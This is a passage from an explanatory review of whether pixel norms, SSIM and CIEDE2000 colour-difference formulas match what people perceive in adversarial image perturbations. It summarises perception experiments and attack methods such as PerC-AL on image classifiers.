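The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. The researchers changed each photograph along ten directions. Two came from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The researchers designed the other eight, which changed one value, 288 values, 30,603 values or all of them. The changed values formed a rectangle in the middle, were scattered at random or surrounded the animal's eyes, and some directions changed only red values. In the designed directions, values below 128 on the 0–255 scale went up and the others went down, to keep them all within the scale.

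Participants saw the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, and they could also step back. Their task was to submit the first version that looked different from the original. They could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 steps in one of the designed directions.

Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20. The researchers kept only participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four checks, which left 42 of the 68.

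#### The cat's eyes

The decisive comparison was between two directions for the cat picture, one changing 288 red values scattered at random and the other changing 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes when each value had moved by 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37. A statistical test on the full spread of answers put the probability of a difference this large at about one in 100,000 if the thresholds had the same distribution.

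Every norm in the table below, on the 0–255 scale, puts the two just-noticeable pictures at different distances from the original.

| Norm | Scattered, a = 62 | Around the eyes, a = 37 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 17,856 | 10,656 |
| L2 | 1,052 | 628 |
| L3 | 409 | 244 |
| L∞ | 62 | 37 |

The left-hand figure is 1.68 times the right-hand one for every p, because 62/37 = 1.68. An L2 threshold of 628 would keep out the visible changes to the eyes, but it would also keep out scattered changes of between 37 and 61 steps, which the typical participant could not see. Raising the threshold to 1,052 to let those in would also let in changes around the eyes that the typical participant noticed.

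L0 does not match human vision either. Both perturbations have an L0 norm of 288 at every strength, yet people first noticed them at intermediate strengths. If L0 matched human vision, people would have noticed them either at the first step or never.

A comparison on the panda image supports the same conclusion. One direction changed the red value of 288 pixels, and the other changed all three colour values of 96 pixels, also 288 values in total. The median threshold was 57.5 for the first and 31 for the second. Both sets of pixels were scattered at random, so attention to the eyes cannot explain the gap.

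Another result breaks a different rule. For every finite p above zero, changing more values should make a change noticeable at a lower strength. But on the panda picture, people noticed a change to a 101 × 101 square at a median of 6 steps, and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and his co-authors suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black and white fur.

### Position, texture and colour

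These failures follow from the formula. Shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels leaves every Lp norm unchanged. As Borji notes, the norm treats all pixels alike, although edges and the regions that attract the eye matter more to people. The norm also depends only on the difference between the two images, not on the underlying picture. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that an Lp bound therefore allows the same perturbations around every image, although whether a perturbation does harm depends on its direction and on the image.

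Engineers who hide watermarks in pictures face the same difficulty. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that people notice changes more readily on flat areas than on textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. It therefore scales the watermark at each pixel by an estimate of the largest change people would not notice there. A single limit for every pixel would either allow visible changes in a clear sky or rule out invisible ones in gravel.

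### Other distances on the same data

Sen and colleagues used the same answers to test three other kinds of distance, and none gave the just-noticeable pictures equal values either.

Earth mover's distance measures how much work it would take to turn one image's histogram of values into the other's. A histogram does not record where each value sits, so the distance ignores whether a given change in values falls on the cat's eyes or the background. The distance at which people first noticed a change was far larger when the change covered the whole cat picture than when it covered a small rectangle in the middle. SSIM failed on the panda, where the score at which people first noticed a change differed between a change to the whole picture and the fast gradient sign attack.

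For the third distance, the researchers compared the 2,048 numbers that the original and altered images produced in the last hidden layer of a neural network, Inception V3. At the point where people first noticed a change to the macaw, the median L2 distance between these features was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. This comparison puts network features at a disadvantage, because the researchers had computed both attacks against Inception V3. An attack that changes a network's classification is likely to change its last hidden layer too, even if a person sees little difference. The researchers did not test LPIPS, which combines several layers and was fitted to human judgements.

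To find the least bad approximation, they divided each distance by a measure of the original image's size and compared how much the results varied across all participants and directions. The results varied least for the L3 norm.

The medians for the cat suggest why a middling p does best. Participants noticed a change to a small rectangle of 288 values at 35 steps and a change to a square of 30,603 values at 12 steps. Those two altered pictures are equally far from the original if p is about 4.4. Participants noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 62 steps, and that picture is as far from the original as the one with the changed square if p is about 2.8. Different pairs of changes need different values of p, and 3 is a compromise.

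### The published version

A later version of the study, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, reports the same experiment but replaces the significance tests with a ratio. For each photograph and each distance D, it divides the largest value of D among the just-noticeable pictures by the smallest. A perfect distance would score 1. Since the experiment covered only ten directions, the researchers regard each ratio as an underestimate. These are the ratios based on median thresholds, leaving out people who gave up:

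| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Network features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |

L3 still does best for the macaw and the cat, but L∞ does best for the panda, so the case for L3 is weaker than it looked in 2019.

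The enormous figures need careful interpretation because the directions include changes to a single red value, which about half the participants never noticed. Changing one value in 268,203 barely affects a score that averages over the whole picture, so SSIM and earth mover's distance are close to zero for this change, and dividing by them gives a huge ratio. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes such tiny changes.

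The 2020 version leaves out the comparison of the cat's eyes with the scattered dots. That comparison remains the stronger argument against pixel norms in general, because the ratios cover only the values of p in the table. It also shows that the ratio for the cat image cannot be below 1.68 for any p above zero.

In its place, the 2020 version gives two examples for the usual L∞ bound of 8/255. In the first, the small rectangle in the middle of the cat photograph changes step by step. Inception V3 classifies the cat as a lynx from step 20 onwards, but people do not notice a change until step 35. The bound excludes all the pictures in between, even though they are misclassified and look unchanged. This counterexample to necessity involves no movement. In the second example, the fast gradient sign attack on the panda becomes noticeable at 4/255, so the bound admits pictures from this attack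 that people can tell from the original.

### How far the experiment reaches

Sen and colleagues list their use of only three photographs among the study's limitations. This matters more for the finding that L3 fits best, which could easily change with a fourth photograph, than for the rejection of the central hypothesis. That hypothesis is supposed to hold for every image, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. The order of the trials was also the same for everyone, so practice or tiredness may have affected some directions more than others.

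Participants could look at the original again whenever they liked. A moderator checking uploads usually has no original to compare against, and would presumably miss many of the changes participants caught. The thresholds therefore suit the strictest reading of "admissible" better than they suit a test of whether a picture looks genuine.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a different task, asking 20 people to each pick the five images closest to a source image from a set of up to 20. Their choices agreed well with one another, but differed from the L1 ranking by more than one of the five images on average. So the mismatch is not limited to tasks that ask people for the first visible change.

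### Would a small enough bound be safe?

Defenders of Lp norms can accept all these objections and still use the norms as a minimum test, as Carlini and colleagues do. If ε is small enough, every image inside the bound looks the same as the original, so the bound describes part of the true admissible set.

How small a change must be to go unnoticed depends on the picture and the attack. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. People mostly missed changes of 1/255, spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, and spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. They saw one picture at a time, but each survey included the original and four altered versions of the same photograph, so they may have been able to compare them from memory.

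*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reported different results with photographs of faces. Participants did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. How altered an image looks also depends on the kind of attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw images from four attacks, all bounded at 16/255, and were asked to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

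A bound that is safe for every picture must therefore be low enough for the picture that shows changes most clearly and for the most visible kind of change. On this evidence, it would have to be below 4/255 for L∞, and perhaps as low as 1/255. Attacks on ordinary networks still succeed at such low thresholds. Redgrave and Czajka found that changes of 1/255 cut a standard network's accuracy on the same set of bird photographs from 74% to 0.15%. Sharif and his co-authors worried that attacks might fail at these thresholds, but they had attacked networks trained to resist small changes, which take larger perturbations to fool.

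This is good evidence for keeping small Lp bounds as a test, because a network that fails at 1/255 misclassifies pictures that most people cannot tell from the originals. The case for 8/255 is weaker. According to *RobustBench*, researchers choose the standard thresholds so that the correct label stays the same, which is a looser requirement than invisibility. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8/255 but makes "no claim of invisibility", and *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, does not describe its perturbations as imperceptible.

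The choice of ε can also change which defence looks best. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on CIFAR-10, one network trained by their own method got 81.3% right at 1/255, compared with 80.1% for standard adversarial training. At 8/255, the conventional bound, standard training did better, with 45.5% against 36.5%. Someone who cares about changes that people miss would go by the 1/255 results and pick the first network.

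Even a safe bound covers only part of the set. Engstrom and colleagues suggest allowing small rotations and shifts as well as small pixel changes. If every allowed change is invisible on its own, an attacker who applies only one kind to each image still produces only images that look the same, so the larger set remains safe. Applying both kinds to one image may add up to a visible change. But the larger set would still leave out the altered rectangle on the cat, which is neither a shift nor a small change in L∞.

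## Does structural similarity (SSIM) match what people see?

An Lp norm adds up pixel differences regardless of what the image shows. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small neighbourhoods of pixels, so the same change can count for more in a clear sky than in gravel. Engineers devised it to judge compressed photographs, and researchers later used it to decide which adversarial images look enough like their originals.

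### Why compare structure?

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) wanted a number that would predict how good a distorted picture looks. Most earlier formulas weighted each pixel error by how visible it should be. Wang and colleagues started instead from the hypothesis that vision is highly adapted to extracting the structure of a scene. Because a surface's brightness depends on the lighting as well as the object, they separated average brightness and contrast from the remaining pattern.

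They illustrated the idea with a photograph of a boat, distorted in five ways. Each version had a mean squared error (the average of the squared pixel differences) of about 210, so all five were equally far from the original in L2.

| Distortion | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brightness shifted | 0.990 |
| Contrast stretched | 0.917 |
| Scattered black and white specks | 0.775 |
| Blurred | 0.705 |
| Heavily compressed | 0.695 |

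Wang and his co-authors say that the contrast-stretched picture is visibly different from the original but still has very high quality, because a simple adjustment would recover nearly everything in the original. SSIM gives high scores to some visible changes by design. That is sensible for judging compression, but awkward for anyone who wants an admissible image to look identical to the original.

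### The formula

The calculation takes a small patch of the original and the patch at the same position in the altered image. Let μ be the mean pixel value of the original patch and σ its standard deviation, which measures contrast, and let μ′ and σ′ be the same quantities for the altered patch. Their covariance, cov, is positive when the pixels that are brighter than average in one patch tend to be brighter than average in the other. SSIM is the product of three terms:

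- luminance: l = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)
- structure: s = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

The luminance term equals 1 when the two patches have the same mean, and the contrast term equals 1 when they have the same standard deviation. The structure term is close to the ordinary correlation between the patches, and it turns negative when light and dark are swapped.

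The constants keep the fractions stable where a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. On the 0–255 scale, C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ is half of C₂. Wang and his co-authors call the 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that other values made little difference. With this choice of C₃, the contrast and structure terms combine into one fraction:

SSIM = l · (2cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂).

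SSIM compares two images within a window of 11 × 11 pixels, which moves one pixel at a time and gives the most weight to the pixels near its centre. The SSIM of the whole picture is the average of the scores from every position, and it is 1 only if the two images are identical.

### The same error in three places

Three different changes can each give a mean squared error of 100. The first brightens every pixel by 10 in a textured patch with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The second adds random noise to the same patch, with a standard deviation of 10 and no correlation with the texture. The third adds the same noise to a nearly flat patch whose standard deviation is 2.

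| Change | Luminance | Contrast × structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured patch, brightened | 22,006.5 / 22,106.5 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Textured patch, noise | 1 | 858.5 / 958.5 | 0.90 |
| Nearly flat patch, noise | 1 | 66.5 / 166.5 | 0.40 |

The noise adds 100 to the variance of each patch and does not change the covariance. The variance rises modestly in the textured patch, from 400 to 500. In the flat patch it rises from 4 to 104, so noise accounts for almost all the variation.

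The combined term can also be written as 1 − v / (σ² + σ′² + C₂), where v is the variance of the pixel differences. Both noisy patches have a v of 100, but the formula divides it by 958.5 in the textured patch and by 166.5 in the flat one. This division models masking, the way texture hides noise.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) disputes that SSIM closely resembles masking. Masking describes how visible one pattern is against another within a single picture, whereas SSIM compares two pictures. This objection seems weak for added noise, since the altered picture contains both the noise and the texture. But Wang and his co-authors did not fit SSIM's formula to measurements of masking, so it may get the direction of the effect right but the size wrong.

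### How well did it predict people's answers?

Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male students, rated each picture from bad to excellent. By every criterion the researchers used, SSIM predicted the average ratings better than three other measures, including one based on mean squared error. But the test covered only two kinds of compression, and the raters judged quality rather than whether they could tell a picture from its original.

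Wang and colleagues devised a search that holds a picture's mean squared error fixed while raising or lowering its SSIM. From one noisy version of the boat, it reached scores of 0.93 and −0.54, and the low-scoring picture had light and dark reversed in places. Sharif and colleagues used this search to choose high-SSIM and low-SSIM starting points for the adversarial images in their L2 study, and people recognised far more of the images that had started high. SSIM therefore captures something about recognisability that the L2 norm misses. It does less well at predicting when a change first becomes visible, as Sen and colleagues found that it did not match people's thresholds.

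### What kind of set does it define?

A threshold on SSIM, say 0.9, defines an admissible set just as a bound on an Lp norm does. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, worked out much of its geometry. Consider a single patch, with its mean removed and all its pixels weighted equally. The altered patches whose combined contrast-and-structure term is at least t form a ball, as they would under an L2 bound. Its centre is the original patch with the contrast multiplied by 1/t, and its radius r, measured as a root-mean-square change per pixel, satisfies

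r² = σ²(1/t² − 1) + C₂(1/t − 1).

With t = 0.9, the radius is about 10 steps for the textured patch above and 2.7 for the nearly flat one. Within a patch, SSIM therefore keeps the L2 norm's assumption about the shape of the set but makes the set's size depend on the texture.

A ball is convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. Convexity makes it easier for an attack to find the nearest admissible image after each step, but the set for a whole picture may not be convex, because its score averages those of many overlapping patches. SSIM is not a convex function either, so an optimiser may settle on a poor solution. Brunet and his co-authors proved that the loss in each of SSIM's two factors is convex close to the original, so the difficulty lies with larger changes.

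SSIM also measures similarity, and subtracting it from 1 does not produce a proper metric. In a metric, the distance between two pictures is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, a rule called the triangle inequality. 1 − SSIM breaks this rule for uniform grey patches with values of 100, 110 and 120. It is 0.0045 between the first two and 0.0038 between the last two, which add up to 0.0083, but it is 0.0164 between the first and the last. Some simple arguments therefore fail for 1 − SSIM. For example, if a classifier's label is constant within a distance ε of one picture, the triangle inequality guarantees that it is also constant within ε/2 of any picture ε/2 away.

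Brunet and colleagues solved this problem by taking square roots. They proved that √(1 − l) and √(1 − cs) are both metrics and can be combined into a single metric, √(2 − l − cs). On 1,700 distorted pictures, this metric had a correlation of 0.967 with SSIM, though it predicted people's ratings slightly less well than SSIM did. A researcher who needs a true distance can therefore use it, but it will mostly treat the same pictures as alike as SSIM does.

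### PASS: align first, then score

SSIM compares patches at matching positions, so shifting the whole image slightly can greatly lower the score. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, proposed the two-step perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) to correct this.

1. Find the homography ψ that best lines up the altered image with the original. A homography is a transformation that keeps straight lines straight, such as the change in a flat poster as the camera moves. The fit ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast.
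2. Compute SSIM between the aligned image and the original: PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(ψ(x′), x).

An altered image then counts as adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and its PASS is at least some threshold τ. Rozsa and his co-authors wanted to admit images that look noticeably different from the original but could plausibly be another view of the same thing, like a face seen from a slightly different angle.

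The definition may be looser than intended, because it doesn't limit how large a transformation the alignment step can reverse. According to the paper, an operator would notice a face with a reversed aspect ratio. But a homography can stretch a picture, so a perfect alignment would undo that distortion and the image would get a high SSIM score.

On MNIST, Rozsa and colleagues found that fast gradient sign images had a smaller L∞ norm than images from a variant that uses the gradient's actual values, but a lower PASS. They read this as evidence that the norms match perception poorly. But they did not ask people to compare the images, so the result shows only that PASS and the norms disagree.

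They also note that a good value of τ depends on the dataset. For ImageNet, they kept only training images above 0.99, while *Facial Attributes* (2018) used 0.95 for face images.

### Attacks guided by SSIM

An attacker can also search for images that fool a classifier while keeping SSIM above a threshold, as Hameed and György (2021) did in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*. Because the full SSIM score is hard to optimise, they set separate limits on its luminance term and its combined contrast-and-structure term, each of which defines a convex region. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) splits SSIM in a similar way to make its version of the attack a convex problem.

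This convenient formulation largely loses masking, SSIM's main advantage over a norm. Hameed and György's constraints use means and variances computed over the whole image instead of a sliding window. Apart from the limit on average brightness, the allowed set is then a single L2 ball for the whole picture, so moving uncorrelated noise from gravel to clear sky leaves the score unchanged.

The SSIM attack still produced better pictures than an attack that penalises a mixture of L1 and L2. In one example, the two attacks altered the same MNIST "3", and the results had almost identical L1, L2 and L∞ norms. The SSIM attack's version had an SSIM score of 0.58 and was easy to read, while the other scored 0.39 and was nearly illegible. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM attack fooled three adversarially trained networks on every image when no minimum score was set.

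The researchers judged by eye that a score of about 0.7 was enough to keep the object in a CIFAR-10 picture recognisable, but that changes could remain visible even at 0.95 or more. A threshold suited to preserving content would therefore be far too low for images that must look identical. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) similarly reports that when an attack following the gradient of SSIM needed heavy noise to fool the network, the photograph was visibly distorted, though it still looked natural.

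SSIM is still in use. *DASH* (2025) limits its attacks by SSIM and reports similar results with LPIPS, the network-based distance that has become SSIM's main successor. But *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) points out that common implementations of SSIM differ in design, so papers that quote the same threshold may allow different sets of altered images.

### Movement

Sharif and colleagues computed an SSIM of 0.36 for the rotated and shifted horse that a classifier had mistaken for a truck. On the boat photograph, pictures with serious blur or compression had scored as high as 0.70, so a threshold low enough to accept the horse would also accept badly damaged pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, adversarial images at 8/255 had an average SSIM of 0.892, and even the tiny movement caused by harmlessly cropping two pixels and resizing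 the picture lowered the score more than the attack did.

Aligning the images should fix most of this, because a homography can reverse a rotation or a shift, though it cannot recover anything that has left the frame. It also applies one transformation to the whole picture, so it cannot put back a single object that has moved against its background.

Wang and Simoncelli (2005), in *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain*, describe another approach that needs no alignment. Their version of SSIM represents each neighbourhood as small wave patterns, recording how strong each wave is and where its crests fall. A slight shift moves all the crests in a neighbourhood by about the same amount, and the formula discounts this shared change. Images that were slightly shifted, rotated or resized scored 0.40 to 0.55 with ordinary SSIM and 0.92 to 0.93 with the wavelet version.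 When Wang and Simoncelli matched 2,430 distorted digits to ten templates, the wavelet version identified 97.7% correctly and ordinary SSIM identified fewer than 60%.

It works only for small movements, and it is even less sensitive to changes in overall brightness. The waves do not register average brightness, so a picture brightened throughout by about 18 steps scored a perfect 1.000.

### Swapped faces and fine patterns

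Two other examples from Sharif and his co-authors don't involve movement. In the first, they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the SSIM between the original and the altered picture was 0.95. Adding random noise to the original gave 0.87, although the noisy picture still showed the right person. In the second, pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, and a noisy copy of the first animal scored 0.77. Any threshold low enough to include the noisy copies also includes the wrong face and the wrong animal. SSIM therefore can't be used to test whether a picture has kept its content, at least when content includes a person's identity. A threshold above 0.95 would exclude all four pictures, which the strictest reading might require anyway.

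Averaging over patches helps explain the high scores. If nine-tenths of the patches match exactly and the rest score 0.5, the picture gets 0.95, whether the changed patches show a face or a wall. Aligning the pictures does not help, because they are already aligned. Wang and his co-authors allow more weight on important regions, but someone must then supply a map of those regions.

Viewing distance causes a different error. From far enough away, a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels can look the same as uniform grey, but *Understanding SSIM* calculates a score of 0.0036 for the pair. Multi-scale SSIM partly addresses this by repeating the contrast and structure comparisons on blurred, shrunken copies of the images, in which the checkerboard fades to grey. The finest scale still contributes to the score, however. Multi-scale SSIM can also fail when a checkerboard is compared with a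 copy that has black and white swapped. The structure term is then about −1, and raising a negative number to a fractional power, as multi-scale SSIM does, doesn't give a real number, so a program may return no valid score.

### Shadows and colour

The luminance term is meant to reflect Weber's law, which says that how noticeable a change in brightness is depends on its size relative to the background level. But the term exaggerates small changes near black. Raising a black patch by 2 steps out of 255 is hard to see but lowers its SSIM to 0.62, whereas raising a light grey patch from 200 to 230 leaves it at 0.990. Aligning the images or comparing them at several scales doesn't change this, because both patches are uniform.

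More basically, SSIM ignores colour. The formula takes one value per pixel, and many programs first convert a colour picture to greyscale, as *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) does when computing PASS. The conversion gives red about 2.6 times the weight of blue, so raising red by 40 steps and lowering blue by 105 leaves the grey value almost unchanged. That change could turn a mid-grey wall mustard brown and leave the SSIM at 1.000.

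Scoring each colour channel separately and averaging the results, as Hameed and György do, would catch that change. But it would still give 0.997 to a light grey wall that turned pink, with red raised from 200 to 230 and the other two channels unchanged. *Understanding SSIM* advises against using the index on colour images at all.

SSIM can also overstate how visible a change is. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method for protecting photographs from misuse by video generators, alters images in a colour space designed around human vision. The paper argues that people notice these changes less, but their SSIM score is 0.80, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 of the five methods it compares.

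## Do colour-difference formulas capture invisible changes?

SSIM can completely miss a change of colour. Manufacturers of paint, textiles and screens need to avoid that error, so they use formulas that predict how different two colours will look. Researchers who attack image classifiers have used these formulas to find changes that are large in pixel values but hard to see.

### Equal steps that look unequal

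Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, made two noisy copies of a bright green patch (RGB 15, 240, 15). They changed the green values at random by up to 15 steps in one copy and made the same changes to the blue values in the other. The two perturbations are the same size in every Lp norm, but only the green noise is visible.

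Equal distances between RGB values do not look equal, partly because the three channels contribute unequally to brightness. On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white and blue only 7%. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) describes coloured light itself by three numbers, X, Y and Z, but equal distances between those numbers do not look equal either, according to CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014).

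### CIELAB

In 1976 the CIE adopted CIELAB, a set of coordinates that spaces colours more evenly. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two lines of work. One followed from David MacAdam's measurements in the 1940s of how precisely people can match colours. His results formed ellipses of very different sizes and orientations, and later researchers looked for coordinates that would turn them into circles. In the other, researchers tried to space the samples of the Munsell colour system evenly by eye.

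To convert a pixel, a program works out X, Y and Z from its red, green and blue values, divides each by the value for white, and computes

- L* = 116 f(Y) − 16, the lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white;
- a* = 500 (f(X) − f(Y)), which runs from green to red;
- b* = 200 (f(Y) − f(Z)), which runs from blue to yellow.

Here f is the cube root, except for very dark colours, where it is a straight line. Because of the cube root, adding a given amount of light changes the coordinates of a dark colour more than those of a bright one. For greys, a* and b* are both zero. A colour's chroma is its distance from the grey axis, and its hue is its direction from that axis.

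The simple colour difference is the Euclidean distance in these coordinates:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²).

For the green patch, lowering the green value by 15 gives a ΔE of about 7.3, and raising the blue value by 15 gives about 2.2. CIELAB thus ranks the two changes correctly, which no Lp norm can do.

### CIEDE2000

CIELAB is still uneven, especially for vivid colours. The CIE published a correction in 2001, CIEDE2000, which Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, set out step by step. It splits the difference between two colours into lightness, chroma and hue, and divides each part by a weight:

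ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)].

(Three further constants are normally 1. The primes mark an adjustment that stretches the a* axis by up to half near grey.)

The chroma weight is S_C = 1 + 0.045C′, where C′ is the average chroma of the two colours. Near grey, S_C is close to 1, so a chroma step of 3 counts as nearly 3. At a chroma of 60, S_C is 3.7 and the same step counts as about 0.8. The hue weight S_H also grows with chroma. The lightness weight S_L is 1 for mid-grey and rises to about 1.75 at black and white.

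The last term, the rotation term, applies almost only to blues. In a strong blue, R_T is about −1.7. If the weighted chroma and hue differences are both 1, the total is 0.55, but if one is 1 and the other −1, the total is 1.92. Without the rotation term, both totals would be 1.41.

On the green patch, CIEDE2000 gives about 3.4 for the green change and 0.5 for the blue one. According to a rule of thumb in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. The green noise should therefore be visible and the blue noise should not, which is what Zhao and his co-authors report.

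In a broader test by Koenderink and colleagues, eight people adjusted a disc until its colour looked clearly different in kind from the ring around it, for 35 colours and in 14 directions from each. CIEDE2000's predictions of which colours have large regions of similar neighbours agreed with the group's results about as well as a typical observer's results did. It predicted the shapes of the regions less well, making them too elongated. After the researchers matched the overall scale, the regions around greys had about three times the volume the formula predicted. A thick black outline separated the disc from the ring, which may have made differences in lightness harder to see. The judgements concerned differences roughly ten times the size of a just-noticeable one, so they test the formula somewhat above the range that matters for invisible changes.

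### Attacks that minimise colour difference

Zhao and his co-authors built two attacks on CIEDE2000. Both compute ΔE₀₀ between each pixel and its original and combine the results into one number for the whole image,

C₂ = √(sum over all pixels of ΔE₀₀²).

The first attack, PerC-C&W, adapts C&W, a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. C&W searches for an image that minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation plus λ times a penalty, which falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer. PerC-C&W replaces the L2 norm with C₂. The right λ differs from image to image, so the program has to repeat the search with many values.

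The second attack, PerC-AL, avoids λ by alternating between two goals:

1. If the classifier still gives the right answer, change the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.
2. If the classifier already gives the wrong answer, change the image in the direction that most reduces C₂.
3. Round the pixel values to whole steps and repeat.

The image therefore switches back and forth between being classified correctly and being misclassified. At the end, the program returns the misclassified version with the lowest C₂.

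They tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, using Inception V3 as the classifier and a chosen wrong label as the target for each picture. The table compares them with C&W and DDN, another attack that seeks the smallest L2 norm. All four succeeded on every picture. The last column divides C₂ by 299, which gives the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel.

| Attack | L2 | L∞ (steps out of 255) | C₂ | Per pixel |
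|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL made larger changes than DDN by both Lp norms but produced about half the colour difference. Its largest change to each image averaged 17/255, about twice the customary L∞ bound of 8/255. The colour difference stayed small because PerC-AL concentrates its changes where CIEDE2000 gives them less weight, in the less visible channels and in vivid colours, where S_C is large.

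That explains how the attack lowers C₂, but the attack was built to lower C₂, so a low value does not show that people see less of the change. Zhao and his co-authors report no test with human participants. All four per-pixel figures are well below 1, so the change to a typical pixel in a C&W image was already within the invisible range. The researchers acknowledge that the visible benefit may be slight when perturbations are small.

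They expect colour distance to help more when the classifier must be confidently wrong. When they required the wrong label's score to exceed the right one's by a wide margin, C₂ rose to 241.92 for C&W and 115.17 for PerC-AL, or 0.81 and 0.39 per pixel. They judged by eye that the PerC images looked better. The PerC images, which had larger pixel changes, also survived JPEG compression better and more often fooled networks not used in the attack. But only 7.2% of the PerC-AL images fooled a second network, VGG-16, compared with 5.7% for DDN.

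Zhao and his co-authors concede that smooth, greyish areas remain a problem. Near grey, the chroma weight does not reduce the calculated colour difference, and a plain surface has no texture to mask the noise. To make use of texture elsewhere, they tried a version of PerC-AL that multiplies each pixel's ΔE₀₀ by 1 − σ, where σ measures how much the neighbouring pixels vary. This moved the changes from smooth regions to textured ones.

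Other attacks exploit colour vision in simpler ways. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) limits the plain Euclidean distance in CIELAB, which is quicker to compute, and adds a method that protects smooth areas. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) shifts the colour information slightly within the image but leaves the brightness in place.

C₂ is now also used to compare attacks. In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), an attack that changes mainly fine detail scored 124.32, between PerC-AL at 90.62 and C&W at 152.51, although it was not designed to minimise C₂. The paper presents this score as evidence that the attack's changes are hard to see. That inference depends on whether a formula for comparing two colours still works when its results are added up over a photograph.

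### From colour patches to photographs

The experiments behind CIEDE2000 used uniform patches of colour. *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* (2022) notes that the CIE later set up a committee to study colour differences in images, but that the experiments it reviewed used simple colour changes applied to whole pictures. Nobody had rigorously tested the formulas on smartphone photographs, because there was no large public set of human ratings. Adversarial noise is even less like a uniform patch, since it varies from one pixel to the next.

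BSI's standard *Colorimetry CIEDE2000 colour difference formula* covers only the colours of objects that reflect or transmit light. It covers screens only when they simulate such objects and the measurements are suitably normalised. A sunlit wall in a photograph plausibly qualifies, but a street lamp or a glint on a car does not.

C₂ shares a weakness of the Lp norms: it adds up the differences over all the pixels and ignores where they are. A C₂ of about 115 can come from a difference of 0.39 at every pixel of a 299 × 299 picture, which should be invisible, or from a difference of 10 confined to a rectangle of 11 × 12 pixels, which would show up as a spot on a clear sky. No threshold on C₂ can therefore accept the first picture and reject the second.

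Colour-difference formulas also handle movement poorly. Shifting the black and white stripes by one pixel, which produces the largest possible L2 norm, also gives every pixel a ΔE₀₀ of 100, the full distance from black to white. C₂ is then 29,900, more than 500 times the PerC-AL average.

### Jumps in the formula

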